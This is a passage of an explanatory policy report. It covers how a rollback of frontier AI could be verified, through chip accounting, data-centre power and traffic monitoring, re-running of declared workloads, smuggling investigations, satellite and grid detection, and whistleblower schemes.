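The group with only published knowledge would gain the most from AI agents, which could replace some of the experts it lacked. It would not need a hidden model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores as high as Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026. By then, Anthropic had already described Claude agents outperforming two human researchers on an open safety problem. Developers sometimes tune models to do well on tests, so equal scores do not prove equal research skill. Still, a rollback of private models would probably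 leave capable AI research assistants available to everyone.

A hidden frontier model would do better research than a smaller one, but it would use up scarce chips. On a 16-chip cluster, it would occupy 13 chips and leave only three for experiments. The owner would need more hardware or a smaller, weaker model.

How far automated research could raise g is disputed. Economists frame the question using a number called the returns to research, which is 1 if doubling all the research ever done doubles the efficiency of training. Above 1, better AI would produce still better AI at an increasing pace, even without more chips. Below 1, the process would slow down. Existing estimates fall on both sides of 1.

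Ho argues that these estimates contain two errors in opposite directions. They assume that methods have improved only threefold a year, which makes research look less productive than it probably was. They also credit researchers with gains that came from using the transformer at ever larger scale, which would end if compute stopped growing. He thinks a runaway acceleration is unlikely but puts the chance of something like a 100,000-fold gain in a single year at about 15%. By the formula above, one such year would cut the 16-chip run from 248 years to 22 hours.

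So far the signs are smaller. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 analysis of the code behind Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The share of working days on which contributors completed very demanding work had risen from about 2% to about 8% in a year. Phil Trammell argues in another Epoch AI report that even millions of virtual researchers could be limited by how well they divide up their work and combine the results.

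These limits would be severe for a covert project. Its AI agents could propose thousands of ideas, but on a small cluster they could test only a few, and none at the scale needed to show that the most valuable methods work. The project could overcome this by using more chips, but that would make it easier to find.

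## Can monitoring of known data centres show that nothing is being rebuilt there?

A developer that deletes a model but keeps its data centre could retrain the model there in weeks or months. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips are doing.

Chips are the part of AI most like the guns and factories covered by older treaties. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. Large numbers of chips are hard to hide. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them, with their servers and cooling, need about 14 megawatts, roughly what 12,000 American homes use on average.

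A data centre can switch the same chips from answering customers' questions to retraining a deleted model within a day. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were calculating without seeing the owner's weights, code or customer data, because rivals would like to steal them.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, and its owner has deleted its best model and promised to use the chips only to run older models for customers. Retraining a 2025 frontier model there would take about 145 days.

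### Counting the chips

The inspectors would start with the register of declared chips and could check a random sample instead of every chip. If cheating affects a fraction *p* of the items on a list, *k* random checks find at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If the owner had removed 100 of its 10,000 chips, checking 300 at random would find at least one missing 95% of the time.

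Counting the chips shows how much computing the site can do and reveals little else beyond the size and layout of the hall. A serial number in the wrong place or an empty slot would be a sign of cheating. A missing chip is more worrying than an idle one because it may be in use somewhere else.

Between visits, software could report where chips are. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes Nvidia's plan to verify the location of chips at non-American companies that rent out AI computing. Nvidia has given no start date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Such checks could show that a chip had left the country, but not that it had moved across town.

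### Recording what goes in and out

Inspectors could follow a data centre's traffic with network taps, which copy everything that passes through a cable. Cankaya and colleagues propose a hashing device that would sit just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. The inspectors would receive only the hashes. The owner would store the messages and have to produce any that the inspectors later asked to see.

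The owner also needs protection against the inspectors. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, would give the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so it could check that only hashes got out. The owner might try to smuggle information out in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their headers, so the device would change the timing and overwrite those parts with random numbers that both sides had generated together. Neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had supplied.

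The device would not stop secret work inside the building, though. An owner could retrain the deleted model and keep the weights on a disk there until it chose to break the agreement openly. Recovering the model would then take only as long as expelling the inspectors, instead of 145 days.

Taps between the servers could help, because the chips in a training run exchange results at every step. Cankaya and colleagues leave that design to later work. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lists the blunter option of limiting the speed of the links between chips so that they can run models but not train large ones. However, a model with a trillion weights needs 13 H100s just to run, so the links within each group of chips running a model would have to stay fast. The limit could only apply to links between groups, and developers may find ways to train with less communication.

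### Re-running a random sample

The hashes do not show which model produced an answer. To check that, the inspectors would pick recorded messages at random, and the owner would load them, along with the weights, into a small cluster in a sealed room that both sides guarded. The cluster would run the declared model again and compare its answers with the recorded ones. The inspectors would learn only whether the answers matched, and the weights and messages would stay in the room.

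The formula for checking chips also works for checking records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an owner that had falsified 0.1% of its records, however many records there were.

An honest re-run may not give exactly the same answer, though, because a model chooses its words partly at random and chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. *DiFR* (2025) tests two ways to handle this. In the first, both sides use the same starting value for the random choices, so an honest re-run should choose nearly the same words. This method needs 5,000 to 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to detect that the model is set up wrongly. The second compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations and can detect small rounding changes from a single token.

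Either method should expose an owner that ran the deleted model and claimed the answers came from an older one, since two different models differ by much more than a rounding change. But the inspectors can only re-run work that the owner recorded. If the owner secretly trained a model and kept it in the building, the inspectors would have no record to sample.

### Does the electricity add up?

Every calculation uses energy, so the inspectors could compare the data centre's power consumption with the work it declared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing this would miss. The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. The owner could run its declared work as cheaply as possible and use the energy it saved on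 something else. In simplified form, the limit is:

H = (C × (r_high − r_low) + S) / r_hidden

- H is the largest number of hidden operations that the meter cannot rule out.
- C is the number of declared operations.
- r_high and r_low are the most and the least energy that a declared operation could plausibly use.
- S is the uncertainty about everything else that uses power, such as cooling.
- r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could use.

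If an owner declares 100 operations that each use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy, each hidden operation uses at least 1 unit, and S is zero, the meter could miss up to 50 hidden operations. The limit can be lower because the hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

On Nvidia's older A100 chips, the hidden share of work, H, came to 116% of the machine's capacity in the worst case, which assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once. H can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast as the declared one. Even a schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work could hide at least 41%, so power readings alone are weak evidence. Re-running the declared work at a clock speed and voltage that the inspectors have observed narrows the gap between r_high and r_low. In the most favourable case, this reduced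 H to 5.9%.

Whether 5.9% is good enough depends on the size of the site. If H100s behaved like A100s and every hidden operation were useful, a cheat using 5.9% of the peak capacity of 10,000 H100s would need about 2.7 years to retrain a 2025 frontier model. Using the same share of 100,000 would take about 98 days. Inspectors would therefore need more precise measurements at the largest sites.

### Recognising training from its power use

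Power readings can also show what kind of work the chips are doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training from running a model, and from non-AI work, with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. It was particularly good at recognising when the chip updates the model's weights at the end of each training step.

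They then disguised training in four ways and tested the software on each disguise after teaching it about the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises. It caught between 48% and 88% for the hardest one, a light form of fine-tuning mixed with other work. A further test that looked for each weight update raised detection of this disguise to at least 98%.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, detected training with 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, using counters built into the chips. The counters need no extra hardware, but a dishonest owner could falsify their readings. Disguising the training reduced detection to 43%.

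Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's supply current while it did only its declared work, then flagged anything that looked different. This method doesn't require guessing in advance how a cheat might disguise training. In tests on an H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds.

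This method depends on an honest baseline recording. When Kimpson slipped 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all the training in the hardest test case, where training shared the chip with customers' work. It also raised no false alarms. Data centre inspectors would therefore have no reason to doubt the monitor, whereas the Allied inspectors in Germany at least knew that they had no baseline. Data centre inspectors would have to watch the recording being made and later test the monitor with disguised training of their own. They would also need recordings from several days, because a monitor set up from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same honest work on other days.

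False alarms would be a problem at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, and the chip was idle for most of that time. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 a day. A large training run would set off thousands of monitors at once, so inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms. But that would make small violations easier to hide. Even a correct alarm shows only that a chip did something undeclared, which could be an honest mistake.

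Putting a sensor on every chip may be impractical, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, considered a single meter for a whole building. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips repeat a cycle about once a second, calculating at full power and then using less while they exchange results. Serving customers' requests produces no such regular cycle. A meter that took two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

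Of the eight disguises tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step worked well. It hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%. If that held for large models, retraining on 10,000 chips would take 280 to 530 days instead of 145.

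These results are encouraging for a rollback, because anyone cheating would have to disguise the training for months. But the power readings were simulated, and other work with a regular cycle can look like training.

### How long until it works?

Three reports from 2024 and 2025 give somewhat different views of how soon governments could use such tools.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, mostly at the RAND research institute, describes six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical and use security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. These could start with little preparation, but their value depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues think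 a state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The chip features could give the most detailed view, but countries might have to replace existing chips to use them. Some of the taps and sensors would work with chips already in place.

The Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, rates rules on data-centre computing as impossible to verify today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Its scheme needs special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to serve as the sealed room. Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. An agreement that exempted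 military sites might be ready sooner, but the owners could cheat at those sites.

In their 2024 report on verification mechanisms, Scher and Thiergart examined three example policy goals and found that many of the ideal technical tools were not yet feasible, but that closer access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often replace them. An inspector living in a data centre would learn much less by watching than the Allied officers at the Krupp works did, and would need access to the software, which would put the owner's secrets at risk.

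The reports mostly agree about which devices to build, so the main question is what governments would do before those devices are ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, argues that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools let them reopen. A shutdown would be far easier to check than a promise to run only certain models, since chips without power cannot compute anything, but every customer would lose the service.

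### What engineers had built by December 2026

By late 2026, engineers had demonstrated several parts of a verification system, but there was no sign that anyone had run a complete one in a working data centre.

| Part of the system | Status |
|---|---|
| Power sensor on a chip | Tested on single H200s, with a small model in Kimpson's experiments |
| Power meter for a building | Tested in simulation |
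| Comparing energy use with declared work | Key quantities measured on A100s |
| Device to hash all traffic at a site | Designed |
| Re-running a sample of declared work | Method tested; pilot system under construction |
| Location checks on chips | Announced by Nvidia, with no start date |

The pilot system comes from Amodo Design, the engineering firm that also tested memory wiping and supplied the chip and current sensor for Kimpson's experiments. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post from summer 2026, describes combining network taps with the *DiFR* method on one rack of H200s. It also says that the startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, which makes the site a better test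 than a developer's own demonstration. The post gives no results for either project.

Few people work on this. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, a TIME article from August (Perrigo, 2026), describes them as a small group of engineers. Naci Cankaya's *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop in Berkeley that drew about 40 people. The attendees mostly agreed on a minimum system, in which owners declare their work and the other side checks it with add-on devices and a sealed cluster. They found the field short of money and skilled people, with almost no researchers in China working on verification for a treaty. The lack of Chinese researchers is a serious gap because China would have to trust the devices in its own data centres and the readings from American ones.

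Money would probably speed up some of this work. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version of their traffic device would cost about as much to develop as a small engineering team costs for a few months. Testing it against a capable state's hackers would take longer. The workshop reached no consensus on whether finished tools would change what political leaders do, since governments may want to race even if they can check on each other.

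### What this adds to a rollback

If the tools worked as planned, inspectors could be fairly confident that declared chips were not retraining a deleted frontier model, because they would have weeks or months to notice the retraining. Re-running samples would also make it risky to offer the deleted model to customers under another name.

The inspectors would find it much harder to rule out a small group of chips running a hidden copy for the owner's use. Sixteen H100s, enough to run a model with a trillion weights, are 0.16% of the chips at a 10,000-chip site, well within the power readings' margin of error. Baker and colleagues also doubt that such sensors could reliably catch small-scale use of a frontier model. They think security features in the chips or taps between them might catch it, because these could show what every chip was doing.

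An agreement that allowed some training would be harder to check than one that allowed none. A sensor that recognises training cannot distinguish an approved update to an old model from part of a secret attempt to rebuild the deleted one. Inspectors would have to repeat sections of the declared training in the sealed room. Baker and colleagues list detecting data and code designed to defeat this check as an unsolved problem.

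None of these tools covers undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat would choose the route least likely to be detected, so stricter monitoring of known data centres would make a hidden one more attractive.

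## Could a secret project, or one run abroad or through shell companies, be found?

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved large numbers there. This smuggling is the best available evidence on how well governments can find hidden chips. Export controls differ from a rollback agreement, but enforcing either one requires investigators to trace hardware through companies that lie about who is using it.

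### Training abroad

A company that cannot import chips may be able to rent them abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), American rules generally let Chinese customers rent computing power in other countries, subject to sanctions lists and limits on what they use it for. In March 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 servers their employer had rented there. The Wall Street Journal reported the trip three months later. If each server held eight H100s, the company had about 2,400 chips, enough to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in about 46 days or that of a 2025 frontier model in about 20 months.

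A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

Renting servers abroad would breach a rollback agreement only if the agreement covered what a party's companies do in other countries. Even then, inspectors would need the host country's consent. The Allies, for example, had no right to enter the German submarine office in The Hague or the German army's sites in the Soviet Union. The United States has more influence over host countries than the Allies had, because it can withhold chips. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will require licences for advanced chips going to five countries,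 with an exception for some American-based companies.

### Chips bought through intermediaries

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in during 2024. A register compiled from sales records would miss these chips, so inspectors would depend on China to declare them.

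The largest alleged case involves servers made by the American company Supermicro. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of these servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as the final user, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker, but not Supermicro itself.

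Supermicro's compliance team held shipments and began audits as the orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The defendants allegedly got the holds lifted and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. They also allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers, using some for an audit in August 2025 and again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras filmed two men preparing the dummies.

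A false label can fool an inspector who only compares serial numbers with a list. The inspector would expose a dummy by making each server do a calculation, for example with the memory-filling tests that Amodo developed for wiping chips.

The first American conviction for smuggling AI chips involved a smaller operation. Alan Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. A prosecutor quoted by KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster, called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets. The company had received more than $50 million in wire transfers from companies and individuals with ties to China. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips that got through.

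In another case, Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap raises suspicion, but alone it doesn't show where the chips went. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, puts Megaspeed's imports at $4.6 billion and found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

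| Case | How it came to light | Time from first known activity |
|---|---|---|
| Rented servers in Malaysia | Journalists | 3 months, to publication |
| Hao Global | Federal investigation, with bank transfers as evidence | 7 months, to arrest |
| Supermicro servers | Company audits and a federal investigation | About 2 years, to charges |
| Megaspeed | Journalists compared imports with Nvidia's counts | About 2 years, to publication |

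Chip companies' own checks have a mixed record. After prosecutors described a plan to send servers to China through a Thai company, Nvidia said the buyers had failed its checks and received no chips from it (CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). But in August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 advanced servers and called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure" (China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). By October, American officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). That month, federal agents arrested the owner of a California company over more than $300 million in servers (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

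Public allegations of AI chip smuggling add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central guess is that these represent 25% of all smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%. It based the central guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The evidence cannot narrow the range much.

Chip smugglers also have to find customers, so journalists can investigate them by posing as buyers, but a government that wanted chips for a secret project would not need to advertise.

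### What size of project could each method catch?

Published research supports the sizes given below for satellites and power data. The others are rough judgements.

| Means of detection | Project it could plausibly catch |
|---|---|
| Chip supply accounting | Tens of thousands of older chips; far fewer if they left the factory after tracking began |
| Satellite images | 10,000 H100-equivalents, using about 10 megawatts |
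| Power-grid data | 16 chips on their own meter, if the utility cooperates |
| Financial intelligence | About 1,000 chips, worth $30 million, bought by a private firm |
| Intercepted communications | Any size, if someone is listening to the right people |
| Staff movements | A few dozen well-known researchers |
| Whistleblowers | Hundreds of people |
| Short-notice inspections | Any size, once the inspectors know where to go |

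### Chip supply accounting

Inspectors could look for a secret project by accounting for chips, much as the IAEA accounted for uranium in South Africa. This is feasible because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, partly because hundreds of existing data centres have enough power to conceal a cluster.

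Chips that have already been sold make a secret project harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced could be traced to an owning company. They expect further work to leave around a million unexplained. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic, estimating in its proposal for a deal between the United States and China that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips today. A third of those, gathered in one place, could retrain a 2025 frontier model in two weeks. But they would start out scattered among many owners, and collecting them would create more chances of discovery.

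*Additional research for Plan A* quotes a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a future secret project, before allowing for the chance of detection. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the 98.5% figure unless the total number of chips grows considerably first.

Accounting for chips should improve with time. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory to a declared site, the stock of unaccounted-for chips can only shrink as old ones fail or become obsolete. However, it can be easier to establish who owns chips than where they are. Megaspeed was a known buyer, for example, but investigators could not locate all of its chips.

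### Satellite images and power data

A large data centre is recognisable in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on much bigger buildings. At 1,000 chips, the equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on software by Joshua Clymer, which identified every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

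Clymer's sample did not include sites that someone was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Scher and colleagues are more confident about finding sites of around 10,000. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers, so they could potentially detect smaller sites.

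Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s with their servers and cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. They would draw it day and night, whereas most businesses use far less when they close. Of 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six drew power that steadily, so inspectors could visit nearly all the suspicious buildings.

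Electric utilities have found hidden power use before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that each site used about as much power as 16 AI chips. The utility compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

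Hidden chips are harder to spot if they share a meter with a much larger user. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that could mask a 16-chip cluster, and calculates how many random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years:

| Secret training run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
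| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |

The biggest runs are the easiest to catch because they need the most sites. Under less favourable assumptions about where the clusters are, catching a 10^26 run would take about 6,700 inspections a year. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. All the estimates assume that an inspector who visits the right site always finds the chips.

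A hidden copy of a frontier model needs only one site, the worst case for random inspection. To have a 95% chance of finding it among 235,000 candidates within two years, inspectors would have to make about 112,000 visits a year. The method also requires a cooperative utility and meters that have not been tampered with, so it suits a government looking for private violators within its own borders. Another country could not rely on it to find a project that the host government was hiding.

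### Money, messages and staff

A thousand H100s cost about $31 million in 2025. A payment of that size by a company with no staff or customers should make a bank suspicious, as Hao Global's transfers probably should have. Financial intelligence could also pick up chip rentals and unusual hiring, as Scher suggests. It would work much less well against a state that paid its own laboratories from a secret budget, and a payment for only 16 chips would not stand out.

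Intercepted communications can reveal a project of any size, but only if investigators know whose communications to intercept. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly used encrypted messaging, yet prosecutors could still describe what they discussed. Harack and colleagues think that methods a state can use without the other side's cooperation work well for tracking broad activity, such as investment in chips and power, but cannot reliably show what the chips are computing.

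Intercepts are also difficult to use as evidence, because a government that publishes them may lose the source but may not persuade its allies if it keeps them secret. Some arms control treaties have at least protected the means of spying. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 33 treaties and found ten clauses that forbade interference with the other side's satellites and similar systems, and seven that forbade concealment. All of these clauses were in treaties between two parties, and an agreement between the United States and China could copy them.

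Staff movements can reveal a project before it has built anything. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. There are so few frontier AI experts that people would notice if several dozen disappeared from public life. Scher also lists interviews with researchers and people close to them, and stings in which agents pose as recruiters for a secret project, which would also make researchers and chip owners wary of offers from real secret projects. But an established company could give its existing staff a second, secret task without anyone changing jobs, and AI agents could do some of the work that would otherwise need new recruits.

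### Whistleblowers

The more people a secret project needs, the more likely it is that one of them will talk. If each person has a 0.1% chance a year of exposing it, the yearly chance that at least one does is about 1% for ten people, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes used three exposed conspiracies, including the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, to estimate that each participant has about a four in a million chance of exposing the secret in a given year. At that rate, a project with 1,000 people would have a 0.4% chance of being exposed each year. Nobody knows the rate for AI projects, but AI researchers might be more willing to talk, since some of them believe the technology could kill everyone.

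Rewards could make people more willing to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, and in 2025 two senators proposed a similar scheme for chip smuggling. Protecting informants matters at least as much. Some Germans who exposed secret rearmament went to prison, and at least one would-be informer was murdered. California passed a law in 2025 that shields some employees of frontier AI companies who report catastrophic risks, and the European Union's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel the same year. Scher proposes secure, anonymous channels specifically for reporting secret AI projects.

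These schemes help people who can trust their own government. An engineer in a state's secret project would have to report to a foreign government or an international body, and would probably need asylum for themselves and their family. The UN Security Council's November 2002 resolution on Iraq set a precedent by letting inspectors take scientists and their families out of the country for interviews, but the inspectors had not taken anyone out by the time of the invasion four months later.

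Offering asylum can also attract false reports. An Iraqi engineer known as Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany, described mobile germ-weapon laboratories, and the United States used his story in its case for war. He later admitted that he had made it up. A whistleblower scheme would therefore need inspectors who could check claims quickly.

### Short-notice inspections

A challenge inspection is a visit that one party demands because it suspects a violation. It can settle a suspicion about a particular building, but someone has to identify the building first. It also works best without advance notice, whereas the Allies usually gave six days' notice in Germany.

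Governments are reluctant to request challenge inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed them since 1997, but no party has ever requested one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that governments don't use such rights when the suspected country has a powerful protector. They suggest that an unusual reading, for instance in power-grid data, should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would help only if false alarms were rare.

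MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that when a project is spread over many sites, evidence at one could reveal the others, because the machines have to exchange results. A single cluster running a hidden model has no such connections to other sites.

### How long would a project stay hidden?

Published estimates are few and mostly concern large projects. Scher and colleagues expect governments could locate large data centres within days or weeks. Parshall's inspection figures assume a two-year target because, if a training run would take longer than that, a cheat would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. At today's faster rate of progress, that limit would be about four and a half months, so inspectors would have much less time.

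Secret weapons programmes have often lasted for years. Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow was about three years old when Western leaders exposed it in September 2009, although their intelligence agencies had known about it earlier. The Soviet germ-weapons programme ran for well over a decade before a defector revealed it. Even so, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) assumes, in line with IAEA assessments, that inspectors would detect about 90% of covert nuclear attempts. Such attempts need uranium or plutonium and special factories, which give investigators more to find than an AI project would.

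### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that each year whistleblowers have a 20% chance of exposing a secret project, and chip accounting and intercepted communications each have a 10% chance. If these chances are independent, the project goes undetected for one year with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648, and for three years with probability 0.648^3, or about 0.27.

Escaping detection is different from not existing. Suppose that at the start the inspectors thought there was a 10% chance that the other side was cheating. The chance that remains after a quiet period is:

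remaining chance = p × e / (p × e + 1 − p)

- p is the initial chance of cheating, here 0.10.
- e is the probability that a real project would have escaped for that long, here 0.27.

The result is 0.027 / 0.927, or about 3%, so three years without signs of cheating have cut its estimated probability by more than two-thirds. This assumes that any cheating began on the first day. If it could begin at any point, those three years are weaker evidence, because a project that started last month has had little time to make a mistake.

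The three channels may also not be independent. If chip accounting and interception find nothing unless a disloyal employee talks, the yearly chance of detection would be only 20%. Some projects may be so well hidden that none of the methods can detect them.

| Assumption | Chance that a real project escapes for three years | Remaining chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Independent channels | 27% | 2.9% |
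| All three depend on one source | 51% | 5.4% |
| Officials dismiss half of all genuine alarms | 56% | 5.9% |
| Half of all possible projects are invisible to every channel | 64% | 6.6% |

If existing searches cannot detect half of all possible projects, waiting longer barely helps. After ten years without a detection, the chance of cheating would still be 5.3%, compared with 0.1% if the detection channels were independent. Inspectors would learn more from a new kind of search than from another decade of the same searches.

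False alarms make officials more likely to dismiss genuine ones. Suppose an honest country sets off a false alarm in 10% of years, and a cheating country does so just as often, in addition to any alarms from real evidence. If officials initially put the chance of cheating at 10%, an alarm in the first year would raise it to only about 32%. The accused country would probably be innocent, and its government would resent the inspection. After several such alarms, officials might well stop following them up.

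### Finding it in time

A discovery prevents the rebuilding of a deleted model only if it comes before the work is finished. At the example's rate of detection, the chances of that depend heavily on what the cheat has kept:

| What the cheat has | Time to regain a 2025 frontier model | Chance of discovery first |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden copy and enough chips to run it | Less than a day | About 0.1% |
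| 100,000 chips, code and data | 14 days | 2% |
| 10,000 chips, code and data | 145 days | 16% |
| 1,000 chips, code and data | 4 years | 82% |

A project with 100,000 chips would be much easier to find than one with 1,000, so a single detection rate cannot apply to projects of every size. Setting up a project would also give investigators more time to find it. If buying and installing 10,000 chips took a year, and the risk of exposure was the same throughout, the chance of discovery before the model was ready would rise from 16% to 45%. That is a good reason to watch purchases and construction instead of waiting for signs of training.

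A 16% chance of being caught might deter some cheats. Parshall quotes a rule from inspection theory that cheating is worthwhile when the chance of being caught is less than gain / (gain + penalty). At 16%, a calculating government would be better off complying only if the penalty were more than five times the gain. To have a 90% chance of finding a 145-day project before it finished, inspectors would need methods that caught 99.7% of projects within a year.

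They would also need time to confirm the finding and respond. In the Supermicro case, seven months passed between the August 2025 audit and the charges, longer than it would take 10,000 chips to retrain the model.

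## Can a ban on AI research be verified?

A limit on chips and training runs weakens as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a single chip could do the work of the 16 that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered after about two and a half years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates as high as 60-fold a year, which would shorten that to about eight months. To keep up, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this for home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

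Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues estimate that the transformer was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress, and another such advance might come with little warning. They would therefore restrict research as well as compute. Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict both if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. Published methods can't be withdrawn, and he considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

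### What would a ban cover?

The draft treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training a model across scattered sites, and work on better AI chips. A division of the treaty's technical body would sort these projects into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited research, which nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

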